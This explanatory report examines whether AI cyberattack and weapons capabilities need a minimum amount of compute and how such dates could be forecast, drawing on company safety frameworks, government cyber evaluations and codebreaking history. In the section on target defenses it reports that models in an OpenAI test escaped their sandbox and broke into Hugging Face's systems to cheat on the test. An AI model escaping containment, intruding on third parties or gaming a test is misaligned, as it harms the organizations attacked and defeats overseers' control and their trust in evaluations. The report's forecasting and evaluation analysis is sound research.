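# How much computing power AI needs for cyberattacks or weapons design, and how to forecast when it will be available

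## What the question asks, and how compute and capability are measured

Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to build and run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Governments and researchers are interested in it because it is expensive, depends on specialized chips, and is easier to measure than most other properties of an AI system. If an AI needed a minimum amount of compute to break into well-defended computer networks or design weapons, officials could monitor the organizations that have that much, and forecasters could estimate when others would have it.

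The question has two parts: whether a given dangerous capability requires a minimum amount of compute, and when that much compute will be available. Minimum compute means the least compute with which an AI can reach the capability, using the methods known at a stated date. Nobody can observe this minimum directly. When a system succeeds at a task, the compute it used is only an upper bound on the minimum, because less might also have been enough.

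The date when the minimum compute becomes available depends on the actor. The first-arrival date is when the best-resourced developer has the capability. The wide-access date is when an actor with a stated, much smaller budget, such as a criminal group, can get the same capability. A forecast that doesn't specify the actor could refer to either date.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on compute, on capability and on risk itself. Regulators can measure training compute easily and forecast it early in a model's development, but it tracks risk poorly. Capability tests track risk better. Direct estimates of risk would be the ideal basis for decisions, but they are still highly unreliable. The paper therefore recommends compute thresholds only as an initial filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny.

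### Counting compute

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the total computation in a job, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or computer.

Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip commonly used as a yardstick, has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format that developers often use for training. A week has about 600,000 seconds, so sixteen H100s at full speed perform roughly 10^22 FLOP in a week. Real training jobs usually achieve less than half the rated speed, so the same work takes two or three weeks. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models with more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute as posing systemic risk. Reaching that threshold in a week would take about 16,000 H100s at full speed, a thousand times as many.

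Two rules of thumb connect these totals to the design of a model. A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it reads and writes text in tokens, units that are on average a little shorter than a word. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. This gives the running compute, which researchers call inference compute:

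running compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Training includes the same forward calculation. It then works backward through the network to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. Two FLOP forward and four backward make six:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters because many current models send each token through only part of their network. Parameters not used for a given token take up memory but add almost no computation.

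Training an imaginary model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^24, FLOP. That would occupy about 3,000 H100s for a week at full speed. Running the model takes 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lets models use up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). An attempt that used all of them would take the imaginary model 6 × 10^18 FLOP, or 100 minutes on a single H100 at full speed. It would take considerably longer in practice, because chips run well below their rated speed when generating text. Training the model takes 300,000 times as much compute as one such attempt, so an actor who could never afford to train it might still run it cheaply if they could get a copy.

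Both formulas are approximations. They leave out the extra computation needed to relate each token to a long preceding text, and a figure for the final training run also omits the experiments that came before it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score, complicates the count because the compute used to run the model on those attempts should be counted as training compute.

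Training compute and running compute can also partly replace each other. AISI found that performance on its simulated attacks would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. Because a trained model's ability depends on how much compute is used to run it, a claim that some amount of training compute is "enough" for an attack is incomplete without the amount of running compute.

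### Grades of capability

"Serious cyberattacks" and "weapons design" each cover a wide range of abilities. The table sorts these abilities by how much of the work the AI does.

| Field | Grade | What the AI does | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Assistance | Answers questions and writes code for a human attacker | The plan and most of the skill |
| Cyberattack | Exploitation | Finds a flaw in software and a working way to exploit it | The choice of target and the rest of the operation |
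| Cyberattack | Autonomous intrusion | Completes a whole attack unaided | The goal |
| Cyberattack | Superhacking | Outdoes the best human teams | The goal |
| Weapons | Explanation | Sets out what is already known | All design and building |
| Weapons | Problem-solving | Helps a builder past specific difficulties | The project, the materials and the handiwork |
| Weapons | Novel design | Produces a new design that would work | Testing and building |
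| Weapons | Prototyping | Carries a design through to a working prototype | Materials, equipment and perhaps hands |

Superhacking is the loosest of these terms because an AI can outdo a human team in different ways. It might find attacks that no human team would have found, or it might do what good human attackers already do, but faster and against thousands of targets at once. Speed and scale depend on running compute, since an attacker can get them by running many copies of an existing model. Greater skill may require a better-trained model.

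In weapons work, the big gap is between solving problems on paper and doing the physical work. A model can do well at explanation and written problem-solving without bringing a novice much closer to a finished product. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two relevant results from biology. In one study, nonexperts with an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Those models are now more than a year old, so the trial is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

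### Where the AI companies draw their lines

The AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company considers stronger safeguards necessary. These thresholds describe what a model can do and include no FLOP figures. They only partly match the grades above.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it automates either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. In a later post, OpenAI defined High somewhat differently, as the ability either to develop working remote exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems or to meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. Under the later definition, a model can reach High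 by assisting with intrusions without automating them.

Critical requires much more. The model must either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. This is the most demanding form of autonomous intrusion and is close to superhacking, but the definition includes no comparison with human teams, so a model could in principle reach Critical while the best human teams still outperform it.

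On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI tested the model further, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, the company released it with stronger protections as GPT-6 Astra. The threshold may change, since Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

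Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July, has no cyber threshold in its main table. Anthropic instead blocks most cyber work on its generally available models and offers fuller access to qualified security professionals in three tiers, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A model can therefore cross a cyber threshold at OpenAI that has no equivalent in Anthropic's policy. The lack of a threshold in the table is not evidence that Anthropic thinks the capability is missing.

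The two companies' thresholds are closer on chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's High level covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold covers models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Both thresholds correspond to problem-solving in the table, where the user has little expertise.

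Both companies also have a threshold for new weapons, but the details differ. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the full engineering cycle for a new or already regulated biological threat by itself when people connect it to the right equipment. The first condition corresponds to novel design and the second to prototyping. Anthropic's threshold is based on whether a model can stand in for scarce experts. A model meets it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs could use the model to go all the way from design to deployment, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's baseline for comparison is a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023.

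These definitions change often enough to cause problems for forecasters. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to its policy for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs (Anthropic, 2026). The main table in version 3.4 of the policy doesn't list that threshold, and in May 2026 Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A 2025 forecast of when a model would "reach Anthropic's threshold" may therefore refer to a threshold that no longer exists.

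Nuclear and conventional weapons get less attention. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats as a research category, which means they need more study before the company sets formal thresholds. Anthropic mentions weapons development in a broader threshold for AI that automates, or dramatically speeds up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, it tests that threshold only in AI research, which it considers easier to assess. So neither company has a working test for AI that designs better missiles, for example.

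Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as one domain and cyberattacks as another. Its method comes closest to defining a minimum, because the company traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each "critical capability level" at the minimal set of abilities a model needs to cause it. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels, for significant but less extreme risks, in the weapons domain but not in cyber. Its evaluators also try to give models the running compute and software tools that future users are likely to have, so their results apply to the whole system, not just the model.

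It is hard to forecast when AI will reach any of these thresholds because few are defined in measurable terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, but evaluators can still disagree about whether a model meets a threshold that uses a phrase like "reasonably hardened", so forecasters turn to numerical measurements.

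### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI builds its cyber version from a suite of narrow, self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting weaknesses. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need, based on timing real experts for over a third of the tasks and on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the whole suite and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. The model itself may take far less time than the human expert, or more.

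The choice of 80% has a large effect. Analysts often describe a model's success with a curve of this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and h is eight hours, the model succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. The five-minute figure is an extrapolation that few test suites could support. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon by a factor of four, or two doublings. In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months. At that pace, the stricter standard delays the date when models reach a given horizon by more than nine months, for the same models and tasks.

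AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. The limit keeps results comparable over time but, as AISI acknowledges, causes them to understate what the models can do. Because the limit is on tokens rather than FLOP, a model with ten times the active parameters uses about ten times the compute for the same number of tokens. Two models with equal time horizons may therefore need very different amounts of compute.

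By the spring of 2026 the suite was becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, solved all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI, since models fail at some things that people do quickly and easily do others that people find hard.

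### Cyber ranges

Real intrusions involve many steps that depend on one another, which separate exercises do not capture. Evaluators can test whether an AI can carry out a complete attack in a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Evaluators record how many steps the model completes, how many tokens it uses, and how many of its attempts complete the whole attack.

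Small failure rates compound over a long chain of steps. If a model succeeded at each step 90% of the time and could never recover from a failure, it would finish all 32 steps in about 3% of attempts. At 97% per step it would finish in 38%, and at 99% in 72%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden new ability to complete whole attacks. Models can in fact retry failed steps, and retrying uses tokens, which is one reason running compute matters more on a range than in a short exercise.

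The Last Ones is easier than a real operation in some important ways. The simulated network is small and undefended, and the attacker starts with initial access. AISI plans to add active defenses to its ranges. It had only two ranges at the time of its report, too few to estimate time horizons, so a result on a range is better evidence about a particular kind of attack than about hacking in general.

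### What counts as having reached a capability

In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Whether GPT-5.5's success rate is good enough for an attacker depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. If failures go unnoticed and the attacker has enough compute for ten independent attempts, a 30% chance per attempt gives a 97% chance of at least one success, and the attacker needs about three attempts on average. An attacker whose first failure alerts the defenders has only a 30% chance.

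The answer also depends on the user's skill and resources. The CSIS article describes actors who already have some of the money, expertise, equipment and access they need, and AI as supplying part of what they lack. The same model may therefore bring an expert with a laboratory within reach of a weapon but leave a novice far from one. People who start with more need less capable AI, and perhaps less compute. In cyberattacks, these differences between users matter less as the model takes over more of the operation, because a fully autonomous attacker needs little from its user beyond a goal.

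Results also depend on the target's defenses. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find information that would help them cheat on the test. Because the models broke into a working company's systems, the incident is better evidence of real-world ability than a result on an undefended range. But a single incident doesn't establish a success rate or show how the same models would fare against a bank or a military network. Forecasters could check a narrower claim, such as that a group with $100,000 and no security specialists can take over a monitored corporate network in half of its attempts.

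## In what sense a capability can have a minimum compute

A criminal group that wants an AI that can break into banks could train one, download one that someone else trained, or in principle discover a way to train one with far less compute. Each route needs a different amount, so "the minimum" can refer to at least three quantities.

The theoretical minimum is the least compute any possible algorithm would need, including undiscovered ones. The known-methods minimum is the minimum compute defined earlier, which counts only methods known at a stated date. The actor's minimum is the least compute a particular person or organization has to supply, given everything they can obtain, including a copy of a finished model.

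| Minimum | What it allows | What makes it fall | Forecast that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Every possible algorithm | Nothing; it is fixed | None directly |
| Known-methods | The methods known at a stated date | Research | First-arrival date |
| Actor's | Whatever the actor can train, copy, rent or steal | Research, and also the release or theft of a model | Wide-access date |

Suppose the imaginary model with 30 billion active parameters can take over a company's network, and nobody knows how to train such a model with less than the 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP it took. That figure is then the known-methods minimum for training. If the developer publishes the parameters, a criminal group can download them and attempt an attack with 6 × 10^18 FLOP of running compute. The minimum for training is unchanged, but the group no longer has to train a model. A forecaster who estimated when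 criminals could buy 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of compute might give a date years too late.

When a capability first appears depends on the minimum compute needed with known methods, because somebody has to train the model before anyone can copy it. The theoretical minimum can't be used to forecast a date, since nobody can tell when, or whether, researchers will find the algorithm that reaches it.

The case for forecasting dangerous capabilities from compute depends on four premises: a minimum compute requirement exists, it is large enough to keep some people out, researchers can estimate it, and it constrains the people who might carry out an attack. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true.

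### Whether a minimum exists

In a narrow sense, if some amount of compute is enough to reach a capability, there must be a smallest amount that is enough, though it could be tiny. This is because compute comes in whole operations, and any collection of positive whole numbers has a smallest member.

The theoretical minimum compute for training is close to zero. A trained model is a list of numbers, and someone who happened to write down the right numbers would have the same model without any training. Nobody could do this by luck. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 60-gigabyte file. That is 480 billion bits, so there are 2^480,000,000,000 possible files of that size. Training uses compute to search for a good one, and a better search method would need less compute.

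The compute needed to run a model is harder to avoid, since the model has to process what it reads and work out what to do. But nobody knows how little would be enough. Researchers in complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, have proved few useful lower bounds, and those often apply only to a restricted class of methods. For example, any method that sorts a million items only by comparing pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. The bound doesn't apply to methods that sort numbers by their digits, because they don't compare pairs. Nobody has even proved that breaking common forms of encryption is hard, although cryptographers have defined that task precisely. There is little prospect of a proof about taking over a company's network, because that task has no precise mathematical definition.

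Some problems have no best algorithm. In *A Machine-Independent Theory of the Complexity of Recursive Functions* (1967), Manuel Blum proved this by constructing problems for which every program can be beaten by another that is far faster on all but a finite number of inputs, so the improvements never end. This is consistent with the whole-number argument, because any single input still has a fastest program, and the endless improvement appears only across infinitely many inputs. There is no evidence that hacking or weapons design resembles Blum's problems, but his theorem does mean that forecasters can't assume every task has a best method for researchers to converge on.

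These results matter little for the known-methods minimum, because at any date people know a limited number of methods, and one of them needs the least compute.

### Whether the minimum is large enough to matter

People learn to hack, so their brains must do enough computation to learn it. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, a person who is a skilled hacker at 30 has used this much compute along the way:

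10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk.

The figure for the brain comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report based partly on conversations with more than 30 experts. The most common way to estimate this is to count the signals that pass between brain cells. One estimate from 1989 multiplied 10^15 synapses, the connections between the cells, by about ten signals per second to get 10^16 operations per second. Other researchers start from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up. Another method uses the brain's energy consumption and the laws of physics to calculate an upper limit.

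Carlsmith found a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required, but warned that the science is far from settled. Sustained for 30 years, his plausible range gives a range of total compute, which the table below converts into Nvidia H100 chips running at half their rated speed, with an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

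| Speed of the brain | Compute over 30 years | H100s needed to do it in a week | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | 33 | $11,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 3,300 | $1.1 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | 330,000 | $110 million |

A hobbyist could pay the lowest amount and a successful criminal group could pay the middle one, but almost no one except large companies and governments could pay the highest. We therefore can't tell from the brain estimate whether a minimum would stop anyone from getting the capability.

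It also has a built-in limitation. The brain might show that some amount of compute is enough for a task, but a more efficient design could need much less. Carlsmith compares this to studying a single old brick bridge to learn how many bricks a new one needs. The old bridge might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how many fewer would do.

Critics also object that a newborn's brain isn't an untrained network. Evolution has already shaped its structure, its rules for learning and some of its instincts, over hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animal lives. If that counts as training, 10^24 FLOP is much too low. The size of the genome limits how much evolution could have passed on directly. Its 3 billion letters hold about 750 megabytes, roughly an eightieth of the imaginary model's 60-gigabyte file. But even a short set of instructions can take a lot of compute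 to find, and AI developers also have to find good designs and learning rules, partly through experiments that use compute of their own.

Other errors make the estimate too high. A hacker spends most of their first 30 years sleeping, walking, making friends and doing other things an AI attacker could do without.

People also learn from far less text than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 30 years. The imaginary model trained on tens of thousands of times as much, 10 trillion tokens. Sight and physical experience may make up for some of the difference, but people probably also learn in ways that AI developers don't yet know how to reproduce. So even if 10^24 FLOP is the right figure for a human lifetime, it is an upper bound only on the theoretical minimum, and only if we leave out the work evolution did. The minimum with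 known methods could be higher. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction between the compute a task requires and the compute required by a system that real engineers could find.

### Whether anyone can estimate it

The training compute of models that can already hack is more direct evidence than the brain, but it too gives only upper bounds. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP completes an attack, and a year later a model trained with 10^24 FLOP completes the same one. The upper bound is now ten times lower, but the minimum may not have changed. Researchers may have found a better method during the year, in which case the minimum fell. Or the method may have already existed but nobody had tried it on a smaller model, in which case the minimum was already at or below 10^24 FLOP.

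A failed test is much weaker evidence about the minimum than a successful one. A model may fail because the testers gave it too few tokens, poor instructions or unsuitable software tools. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP that fails a test today might, after such improvements, perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^26, so its failure doesn't prove that 10^25 is too little.

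To establish a true lower bound, researchers would have to rule out every known way of training a model and every known way of using it. In practice, the best available evidence is that several skilled teams have tried hard to get a small model to succeed and all have failed. Few teams have a reason to try, because developers gain more from demonstrating their models' abilities than from establishing the limits of small models.

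Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that forecasters can't reliably use scaling laws to calculate how much training compute a model needs to reach a given level of hacking ability. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate a model's training compute to how well it predicts text. They have worked for text prediction, but many practical abilities improve irregularly as compute grows, and researchers often fit the formulas to fewer than 100 models. Hooker notes that ability at writing code is an exception, because it has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. But writing code is only part of carrying out an intrusion, so the exception doesn't give forecasters a formula for the whole task.

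Hooker's main evidence is that small models kept overtaking larger ones. Over two years, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77%. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. She attributes such gains largely to better data, better designs and improvements made after the main training run.

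Comparing parameters exaggerates the difference in compute, however. Llama-3 8B's training used about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's about 3.5 trillion, so the formula for training compute gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama, the better model, had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute. A fivefold difference still undermines any claim that a particular level of ability requires a particular amount of compute.

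She also points to a biology-specific threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, which required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 operations. One model soon used about six times that amount but did not appear noticeably more dangerous than its predecessors, so there was no sign of a jump in capability at the threshold.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what compute thresholds are for. They want to use compute only as a first filter, the role Koessler and her coauthors gave it in their comparison of thresholds. Cloud companies can help verify a developer's training compute without seeing inside the model. The filter is also fairly hard to evade, because cutting training compute to stay below a threshold usually produces a weaker model.

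A compute filter can work well even if no useful minimum exists. It only needs to pick out the models most worth testing, and selecting a harmless one leads to an unnecessary test. An estimate of a minimum is wrong if even one model using less compute has the capability. Hooker's examples are therefore stronger evidence against precise estimates of a minimum than against Heim and Koessler's filter. They don't show that compute is irrelevant, since the same methods applied with more compute have usually produced more capable models.

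The proposals for improving the filter also don't help forecasters much. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with a ranking based on several measures and have regulators examine the top 5 to 10% of models each year. That would keep the workload manageable, which matters because *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. But the cutoff would change as new models were released, so a model could fall out of the top 10% without becoming any less dangerous.

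### Whether it constrains real actors

Someone who can get a trained model doesn't have to meet the training minimum. They might download an open-weight model, pay for access to a commercial one or steal the parameters. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For the imaginary model, 1% would be 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take about 30 H100s running at full speed for a week, instead of 3,000.

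Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also lowers the amount of compute the developer must supply. The total compute behind the new model may still be very large, because it includes the compute used to train the stronger model. A compute threshold that counts only the developer's own training run may therefore miss the new model.

The first developer to reach a capability can't rely on copying in the same way. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argues for watching the biggest training runs because the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. New dangers would therefore probably appear in those models first. This is a reasonable argument about where dangers would first appear, but it doesn't show how long they would stay confined to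 the companies that could afford such runs.

How much compute an attacker needs depends heavily on developers' decisions and security. If a developer keeps its model's parameters secret and prevents customers from using the model for attacks, a criminal group may still need close to the full training compute. Theft or public release of the parameters could immediately remove that requirement. Developers can partly reverse a decision to sell access by closing accounts or adding restrictions, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

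Actors who have a copy of the imaginary model are still limited by the compute they need to run it. One attempt takes little compute, but attacking thousands of targets at once takes thousands of times as much, so a small group might have the capability without being able to use it on a large scale.

### Codebreaking as a test case

The known-methods minimum is unusually clear in codebreaking, because the task has an exact definition and mathematicians can estimate how many steps the best known method takes. Most of those steps are whole-number operations, so FLOP isn't the right unit. The attacker's computer also needn't run an AI. But people have forecast for decades when a known amount of codebreaking computation would become affordable, and their record gives some idea of how well such forecasts can work.

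The simplest case is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES uses a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56, or about 7.2 × 10^16, possible keys. An attacker who tries them one at a time will on average succeed halfway through, after 3.6 × 10^16 attempts. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in less than a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys per second. At that speed, an average search takes:

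3.6 × 10^16 keys ÷ 9 × 10^10 keys per second = 4 × 10^5 seconds, or about 4.6 days

The machine found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours, which was lucky. The amount of work an attacker would need to do with this method had been clear since 1977, and the main uncertainty was how quickly the hardware would become cheaper.

Even for DES, the minimum compute depended on how much data the attacker had, as well as on the number of possible keys. In 1994 Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese cryptographer, demonstrated an attack that needed thousands of times less computation than trying every key. But it required nearly 9 trillion samples of text in both original and encrypted form, which few real attackers could collect.

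For RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, the calculation is more complicated. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, which here means finding the two prime numbers that somebody multiplied to make a much larger number. The best general method in the published literature has long been the number field sieve. For a large number N, its running time grows roughly in proportion to:

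exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula leaves out the effects of software and hardware, so it is better for comparing two numbers than for predicting the work needed to factor one. For an 896-bit number, ln N is about 621 and the exponent is about 56.7. For a 1024-bit number, ln N is about 710 and the exponent is about 60.1. The exponents differ by 3.4, so the 1024-bit number takes about e^3.4, or 30, times as much work. By the same method, a 2048-bit number, the size that *Is RSA broken?* (2026) lists as the current standard, takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one.

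The formula agrees reasonably well with expert judgment. In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number, using many machines for a total of about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* reports that Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team, expected the next challenge number, the 862-bit RSA-260, to take roughly three times as much computation. The formula gives 2.6 times. For a 1024-bit number, it gives 200 times as much computation as RSA-250, or about 540,000 core-years on the same processors.

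In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul used calculations of this kind to produce a table of the key sizes that would be safe in each year up to 2050. They judged that DES, which has a 56-bit key, had been safe enough for commercial use in 1982. They then assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months and attackers' budgets every ten years. Between 1982 and 2020, that gives 25.3 doublings in computing power per dollar and 3.8 in budgets, or about 29 in total. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a key would need just over 85 bits to be as safe in 2020 as DES was in 1982. They rounded this up to 86.

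For RSA, Lenstra and Verheul also had to guess how fast factoring methods would improve, and they assumed that the work needed to factor a number of a given size would halve every 18 months. Their table gave 952 bits as the safe size for 2000 and 1,881 bits for 2020. The public factoring record was 829 bits in 2020, and in late 2026 it was still below 952 bits. They had good reason to leave a margin, because they wanted to protect users against well-funded attackers. But anyone who read the table as a forecast of when researchers would first factor numbers of each size would have been more than 25 years early for 952-bit numbers.

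The 2026 records also illustrate that a long period without success can be weak evidence that computing power was lacking. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced on September 3 that he had factored RSA-260 (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026). Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, factored an 896-bit number with Claude on September 19, according to his own notice, *RSA-896* (2026). The earlier record had stood for more than six years, although the next number on the list needed only about three times as much computation. Many organizations had enough computing power for that, but apparently none of them had finished the job.

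AI coding agents helped with both records by adapting existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, as Ivezic (2026) described in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Both computations still used the number field sieve, and Weis's ran on chips that would otherwise have been idle. The agents mainly reduced the skilled human work needed to use computing power that had been available for years, a change that a forecaster looking only at compute would have missed.

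Better methods can lower the calculated minimum. In November 2026, Kovacs reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found a way to factor 1024-bit keys with less computing power. The 30-fold ratio therefore holds for the standard sieve and may overstate how hard a 1024-bit key is to factor with the newer method. Keys of 2048 bits remained secure.

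The agents also found a way to forge RSA-1024 signatures with less computing power. An attacker who only wants to forge a signature may not need to factor the key, so the minimum compute for "breaking RSA" can depend on the attacker's goal. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) described another attack, on RSA without the usual protective formatting. That attack was within reach of governments, though not yet very practical.

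Newer forms of cryptography have had similar surprises. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains why the two are different kinds of evidence. The HAWK attack takes only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and directly demonstrate an upper bound on the compute needed. The AES attack only makes an infeasible calculation somewhat less infeasible, so its upper bound is theoretical and experts have to check the mathematics.

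On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so the theoretical minimum for breaking these systems had been lower than people thought since the systems were first used. The known-methods minimum fell in 2026, without any increase in the computing power available to attackers. The companies described no immediate threat to the public, but they moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

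Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, so most people still can't calculate the new minimum. In the 1970s, the IBM researchers who designed the DES cipher similarly kept a powerful codebreaking technique secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Academic cryptographers didn't publish it until around 1990. Before then, anyone relying on published research would have overestimated the work needed to break ciphers vulnerable to it. A minimum calculated from published methods is therefore an upper bound on what the best-informed attacker needs.

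## How much training compute AI hacking has needed

No formula gives the compute needed to break into a computer network, as one does for factoring a number of a given size, so researchers have to work backward from models that can already do it. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers often publish the number of active parameters and training tokens, and outsiders can test how well the models hack. Those two numbers are enough to estimate a model's training compute, which is an upper bound on the minimum needed for any hacking task the model completed.

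Closed models are usually better at hacking, but their developers rarely disclose enough to do this calculation. A bound on the compute needed for a new level of hacking therefore tends to come some months after a closed model reaches that level, when an open model matches it.

### What open-weight models have done

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. It used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. AISI classed 18 as suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task.

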